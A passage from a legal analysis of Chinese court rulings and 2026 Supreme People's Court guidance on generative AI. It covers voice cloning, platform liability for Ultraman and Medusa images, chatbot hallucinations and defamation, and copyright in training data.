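Article 4 largely follows Yin's case on consent. It requires the consent of the person whose voice it is, so a copyright owner's permission is not enough. But the SPC did not define how specific that consent must be, whereas the Beijing judges looked for informed consent to AI use. A recording contract that allows "all uses" might therefore satisfy Article 4 but not the Beijing judges. In its commentary on Yin's case, Marks & Clerk advises companies to obtain separate permission for AI use. Article 4 also makes an exception where the law provides otherwise. The Civil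 Code allows some uses of a person's likeness without consent, for example in news reporting, and its Article 1023 presumably extends these exceptions to voices.

Article 4 introduces a new requirement that the claimant prove her voice was used as training material. In Yin's case, the source of the training audio was evidence that the synthetic voice was hers, not a separate requirement. The new requirement partly addresses the worry about strangers who happen to sound alike, but it is difficult to prove because the developer holds the data. In copyright cases, the Opinions require a developer who denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data, according to China Youth Daily (中国青年报). Article 4 contains no such rule for voices, but Jiahan He has proposed one that would require the developer to prove that the claimant's voice was not in the data.

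The three features that the system must imitate come directly from the Beijing judgment, but Article 4 adds "and so on", which leaves room for others such as a distinctive laugh. Article 4 does not specify who must be able to identify the person, so it does not settle the disagreement between the Beijing and Chengdu courts. The SPC's summary of Yin's case supports the Beijing court's position, because under that summary recognition by the public "within a certain range" is enough.

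Article 4 has a similar rule for digital figures that use a real person's name or face, but that rule applies only once someone has used or published the figure. The voice rule has no such condition, so read literally, it covers a clone that never leaves the developer's computer, although a claimant would struggle to discover such a clone or show any loss.

### Cases the wording leaves in doubt

Article 4 deals only with generative AI, so it does not cover a human impersonator. A harder case is a company that hires an impersonator, trains a model on the impersonator's voice with their consent, and sells a voice that everyone takes for a famous actor's. The voice rule in Article 4 does not fit this case because the company never trained the model on the actor's own voice. The actor could still sue under Article 1023 of the Code, because Article 4 is only guidance on how to apply the statutes.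 A court using the Beijing test would then ask whom listeners recognise. If the company also used the voice to spread falsehoods that damaged the actor's reputation, another sentence of Article 4, which does not mention training, would apply.

The phrase "training material" may also be too narrow for current technology, because some systems copy a voice from a short sample that the user supplies after training. A court could read the phrase to cover that sample, and it would have good reason to, since the harm is the same.

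A developer may train a model on an actor's recordings, mixed with thousands of others, without any output sounding like the actor. A voice claim then fails, but a claim over personal data may succeed. The Beijing Internet Court allowed a data claim in a dispute over face-swapping. A company had taken videos by a blogger named Liao, replaced Liao's face and sold the results as templates. The court found that the company had not infringed Liao's likeness, because viewers would recognise somebody else and the remaining costumes, make-up and camera work were not part of Liao's identity. It still held the company liable for processing Liao's facial data without consent.

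A voice actor could argue the same way, but Article 6 of the Opinions makes the argument harder if the recordings were lawfully public. Training on public personal data within a reasonable scope is generally lawful unless the person has expressly refused or the training has a major effect on their interests. Judges must consider how sensitive the data is and what use the person could expect when making it public. An actor who releases an audiobook expects people to listen to it, but that doesn't mean the actor has agreed to its use in training a competitor.

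### Voices and faces of the dead

Article 4 also covers AI "revivals" of dead people. If someone makes or uses a digital likeness of a dead person without authorisation and this harms the person's name, likeness or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* describes this as a response to a growing practice. The relatives have to show harm, whereas a living person need only show that they did not consent. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a cloned voice with no picture, because it mentions only a "digital likeness", while the sentence before it lists likenesses and voices separately.

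### Stopping a clone before judgment

Yin sued in 2023 and won in April 2024. That is quick for a lawsuit, but a fake video spreads much faster. Article 997 of the Civil Code lets a person ask for an injunction if someone is infringing their personality rights, or is about to, and delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. In September 2025 an SPC vice president said that courts would use this power more, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025). Article 8 of the 2026 Opinions explains how to apply Article 997 to AI.

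Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's research office, gave the example of a victim whose face is used in fake material to spread sexual rumours. If the victim has evidence and would otherwise suffer harm that is hard to repair, the court can order the users responsible to stop, Xinhua reported. The court can also order online platforms and AI services to take measures to keep the harm from growing. A voice actor in Yin's position might find an injunction harder to get, because lost fees are much easier to compensate with money than the harm from a sexual rumour.

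## Holding AI services and their users liable for what is generated

The companies Yin sued had built or sold a copy of one person's voice. A company that runs an image generator or a chatbot is in a different position, because users decide what to ask for and nobody at the company sees most of the output. Courts have had to decide when the company is liable for a picture that copies a protected character or a statement that defames someone, and when the user is liable.

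### An image service that produced Ultraman

The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled first, on 8 February 2024. Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese studio that owns Ultraman, had granted a Shanghai company an exclusive licence for China, including the right to sue. In late December 2023 the licensee tested Tab, an AI drawing website. According to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to the original character. Prompts for Ultraman with long hair or in a cartoon style produced those variations.

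The court presumed that the operator had access to the original works because Ultraman is well known in China and major streaming sites carry the series. It found that the pictures reproduced the character's original expression, which infringed the right of reproduction. Some pictures kept part of that expression and added new features, which infringed the right of adaptation. The court did not rule separately on online dissemination because that claim concerned the same act.

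Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, read this as strict liability. On their reading, the similar pictures were enough to make the operator liable, regardless of what it knew or could have prevented, or who typed the prompt. That fits the finding of infringement and the order to stop, but the court looked for fault before it awarded damages, and it used the Interim Measures at that step.

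The operator argued that the Measures did not apply to it because it had only connected its website to another company's model. The court replied that the Measures also cover companies that offer AI this way. It found that the operator had no channel for complaints, had not warned users against infringing other people's rights, and had not labelled the pictures as AI-generated. The court tied each of these missing precautions to an article of the Measures, and concluded that the operator had failed to take reasonable care and owed compensation.

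Some of these omissions are better evidence of fault than others. The licensee could have used a complaint channel to stop the pictures without a lawsuit, and a warning might have deterred some users. A label would not have made the pictures less similar to Ultraman, although the court thought labels protect rights holders as well as the public.

By the time of the trial, the operator had blocked some keywords, but other prompts related to Ultraman still worked. The court ordered it to keep adding measures until no such prompt produced a substantially similar picture. That order is hard to meet for a company that does not control the model, because nobody can list every description that might lead a model to draw Ultraman. The court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan but refused its request to remove Ultraman from the training data. It said that providers should not carry too heavy a burden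 while the industry is young.

### Platforms where users train the models

The same licensee also sued a platform in Hangzhou that let users train and share LoRA models. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRA models on them and published the models, so that other users could generate images of him.

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform was a contributory infringer, meaning it was at fault for helping others infringe copyright. The platform had not infringed directly, because its users had chosen what to upload, generate and publish. The judges accepted that a platform cannot fully control what its models generate and has no general duty to screen everything in advance.

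The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the facts that nevertheless counted against this platform. It had listed the Ultraman models under "Recommendations" and "IP Works" on its home page, earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models. It stated in its terms that it would not review uploads. It started blocking infringing content only after the licensee sued, which the court took as evidence that it could have acted earlier. The judges also reasoned that, although the output of an ordinary image model is hard to predict, a LoRA model trained on Ultraman reproduces the character consistently, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement.

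The platform invoked the safe harbour rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, under which an online service is not liable for its users' content if it acts promptly once notified. The court rejected this defence because the platform should have known about the infringement. Under the exception in Article 1197, known as the red flag rule, a service that knows or should know that a user is infringing someone's rights and does nothing is jointly liable with that user, even if nobody has complained.

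The licensee had claimed 300,000 yuan and received 30,000. The platform also had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models. Only the licensee appealed, mainly to add a finding of unfair competition, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the original judgment on 30 December 2024.

*给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin, 2026) describes the "Medusa" case, which involved a similar platform and which the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court decided on appeal on 29 April 2026. A user surnamed Li had collected more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in *Battle Through the Heavens* (斗破苍穹), trained two LoRA models on them, and published and sold the models. The court held Li liable but cleared the platform, which had put a reporting function on its model pages, reviewed models before publication and removed the infringing material promptly once notified. The judges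 also thought that ordinary attention was not enough to recognise the infringement, because that required judging whether the output was substantially similar to Medusa.

The platforms' precautions explain the different outcomes better than the supposed difficulty of recognising Medusa. A LoRA model trained on a single character is meant to reproduce that character, as the Hangzhou judges had noted. But the Shanghai platform had safeguards in place before anyone complained, whereas the Hangzhou platform promoted the infringing models and did not act until it was sued.

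| Case | Defendant's role | Type of liability | Deciding facts | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Ultraman (2024) | Offered image generation through another company's model | Direct infringement, with fault considered for damages | Similar pictures; no complaint channel, warnings or labels | 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou Ultraman (2024) | Hosted and promoted users' LoRA models | Contributory infringement | Home-page promotion, profit, predictable output, no action until sued | 30,000 yuan |
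| Shanghai Medusa (2026) | Hosted a user's LoRA models | None for the platform; the user was liable | Reporting function, review before publication, prompt removal | None from the platform |

### Chatbots that make things up

AI services also produce false statements that look plausible, often called hallucinations. The first Chinese lawsuit over one began in June 2025, when Liang, a relative of a student, asked a chatbot about admissions to a university and received wrong information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's official admissions information, the chatbot's next answer acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

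The court dismissed the claim. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot make a binding promise, and the judges did not treat the promise as the company's own. The court also found that the company was not at fault for the wrong answer. Providers must strictly screen for toxic, harmful and illegal content, but no rule sets the same standard for ordinary inaccuracies, as Workers' Daily (工人日报) reported in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). It is also not technically possible to check the accuracy of everything a model generates, and the company had warned users that answers might be wrong.

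The provider, Baidu, lost a case about a false criminal record. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his name on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Its AI answer falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through its hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the core falsehoods never fully disappeared, Legal Daily reported.

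Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable and that the law should treat its technology as neutral. Courts at two levels rejected both arguments. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reasoned that Baidu's system had actively combined and processed information and displayed the result to the public. It concluded that Baidu was the producer and publisher of the answer and owed a higher duty of care than a service that merely passes on other people's words.

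Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, damages for emotional distress, and an eight-month apology on Baidu's home page. He received a written apology and no money. The court cited the early stage of the technology and Baidu's later corrections. The corrections are relevant, but how new the technology is does not affect how much a lawyer loses when clients read on a search engine that he is a criminal.

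Two differences help explain why Baidu lost and Liang's chatbot company won. Liang could check the answer against the university's website before relying on it, but Li could not correct what strangers read. Falsely reporting a criminal conviction is also a foreseeable danger for a service that answers questions about named people. Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and other scholars cited by Legal Daily recommend that such services check authoritative databases or several sources before stating that someone has broken the law.

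### The user who publishes the falsehood

A user who publishes AI output can be liable even if the errors came from the model. In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court reported a case about a video on the death of a livestreaming host. The defendant had asked an AI tool for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage viewers to look after their health, then had the tool add material from news reports and recorded the revised script unchanged. The video included statements that the host had streamed for 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor advised rest.

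The host's agency sued for defamation, seeking 30,000 yuan. The defendant submitted a screen recording of the prompts to show that AI had written the script from published reports. In its account of the case, the Beijing Internet Court said that a user who publishes AI output has a duty to verify it. The defendant had not named or checked the sources, and could not prove the claims about the agency. The court ordered the defendant to apologize and pay an undisclosed sum in compensation. The defendant had also failed to label the video as AI-generated, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026).

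The screen recording proved that the defendant had not invented the story, but it also showed that no one had checked the facts between the prompt and publication. A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district took a similar approach to a blogger whose AI-written article had falsely presented an unrelated business as a major subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger had to publish a correction and pay 30,000 yuan.

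### Notice and action for personality rights

The 2026 Opinions set out separate rules for personality rights and copyright. Article 7 covers harm to reputation, privacy and other personality rights. When an AI service generates infringing content on its own, its provider becomes liable if the victim notifies the provider and the provider does not promptly stop generating that content or take other necessary measures. The notice must include the victim's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement.

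Article 7 also makes users liable for the harm that results when they deliberately prompt an AI service to produce infringing content. The provider can be liable too if it ignores a notice, and the measures expected of it include blocking the prompts.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's research office, justified waiting until someone complains by saying that providers cannot predict and check everything their services generate. There is too much output, and it depends on the training data, the model's parameters and what users type, according to Beijing News (新京报), in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). The drafters also considered AI services similar enough to older online services to apply the safe harbour rule by analogy, People's Court Daily reported.

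The analogy is weaker for hallucinations. Article 1195 protects a website from liability for what its users post, but no user wrote the false statement about Li. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, therefore argued that the safe harbour could not protect Baidu. Li would probably still win under Article 7 because he complained before suing. But people cannot send a notice about a false AI answer they do not know about, and they may have lost clients by the time they find out.

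Removing a falsehood is also harder for an AI service than for a website, because a model can generate it again in answer to a differently worded question. Article 7 does not specify how thorough a provider must be, so judges may face the same problem that the Guangzhou court faced when Tab's keyword filters failed.

### A broader test for copyright

Under Article 12, the copyright rule, courts are to divide responsibility between developers, providers and users. According to People's Court Daily, they are to consider the type of AI service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, what precautions it took and how it profited. Nobody escapes liability merely because AI generated the content. The SPC's Li Jian said responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care.

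The rule also splits the burden of proof. The rights holder must provide initial evidence that the AI service generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence about where the training data came from, how the model was trained and how it works, China Youth Daily reported. If a party holds relevant documents or data and refuses to produce them without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain.

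Training data matters because similarity alone does not prove copying; a model that was never trained on a work may produce something similar by coincidence. The Guangzhou court had to presume access because Ultraman is famous, but an obscure illustrator could not rely on that presumption. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that the disclosure duty was the most important breakthrough in these rules. The duty is less useful against a company like Tab's operator, which bought access to another company's model and may have no training records to disclose.

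A user infringes copyright if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar, unless an exception such as fair use applies. A user who asks for "a superhero" and receives Ultraman has a much better defence than one who types "Ultraman", who will struggle to deny knowing the character.

### Are precautions still required before a complaint?

The Guangzhou court expected the operator to have safeguards from the start. Article 7, by contrast, makes liability depend on what a provider does after it receives a notice, so someone who read only that article might conclude that an AI company can wait for complaints.

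That would be a mistake in copyright cases. Under Article 12, judges are to consider a party's precautions, and the reported text does not make liability conditional on a notice. The Medusa case, decided four months before the Opinions, shows how considering precautions can help a careful provider. The Guangzhou precautions therefore still matter in copyright cases, but as evidence of care rather than as a checklist. Missing labels should count for little if they did not contribute to the copying.

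In personality rights cases, the precautions matter less unless the red flag rule applies. The Opinions contain no separate article on this rule, but the SPC's judicial committee said that courts may use Article 1197 against AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. Article 1197 works well if users openly share defamatory deepfakes on a platform that promotes them. It fits hallucinations less well because, like Article 1195, it refers to infringement by a user. To hold a provider liable for an invented conviction before any complaint, a court would have to extend the red flag rule by analogy too, or use the general fault test in Article 3.

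A complaint channel remains important in both areas, because a provider that gives victims no workable way to notify it should not benefit from a lack of notice.

### Training on works without permission

Whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission is still undecided, but the SPC's drafters set out both sides in their commentary. Supporters of allowing it compare training to human learning. They argue that training does not interfere with the normal use of a work and that the resulting model does not usually reproduce it. They also argue that individual licences would be prohibitively expensive because training involves so many works and scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce works or generate content that competes with them. They add that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that existing law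 leaves no room for a training exception.

The last objection is the hardest to answer because Article 24 of the Copyright Law, which lists the uses people may make without permission or payment, does not include AI training. Its catch-all clause covers only exceptions in other laws and administrative regulations. Cai and Qiu conclude that training fails at this first step, before a court considers whether it harms the copyright owner. A 2011 SPC policy document gives developers some support because it lets courts weigh factors similar to those in American fair use law when innovation requires it. Scholars disagree about whether it allows new exceptions or only helps judges apply the listed ones.

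Some scholars argue that training needs no exception. One theory, described by Ran and colleagues, is that training breaks works into data for statistical analysis and so does not use their expression. Another is that copies held briefly in a computer's memory are not reproductions under Chinese law. This would help few developers, because they normally download and store their training data first. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, the law firm Han Kun (2026) says that loading and storing works for training probably infringes the reproduction right.

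The Hangzhou Ultraman ruling is the closest a court has come to approving training. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the court recognised data training as fair use. Ran and colleagues read the ruling more narrowly, noting that the judges discussed fair use only when refusing to order the deletion of all Ultraman material. Both readings have some basis. In the passage Cai and Qiu quote, the judges discussed generative AI training in general and said it could be fair use if there was no evidence that it aimed to use a work's original expression or harmed the owner's interests. But users had trained the models, so the court did not have to decide whether a developer could do the same. The appeal court declined to comment because nobody had appealed on that point.

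In the Medusa case, the judges took a different approach, holding that training a LoRA model infringes the reproduction right only if the model later generates something substantially similar to the original. They reasoned that the model stores compressed statistical patterns, not the pictures themselves. This reasoning would help a developer whose model never reproduces its training data, but it does not obviously excuse the copies in the training set, which anyone can open and view.

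In late November 2026, Cai and Qiu concluded that existing Chinese cases still did not settle the question for developers who train their own models on lawfully obtained works. Until a court settles it, the disclosure duty in Article 12 puts those developers in an awkward position, because showing that a model did not copy one work may require producing records that it trained on thousands of others without permission.
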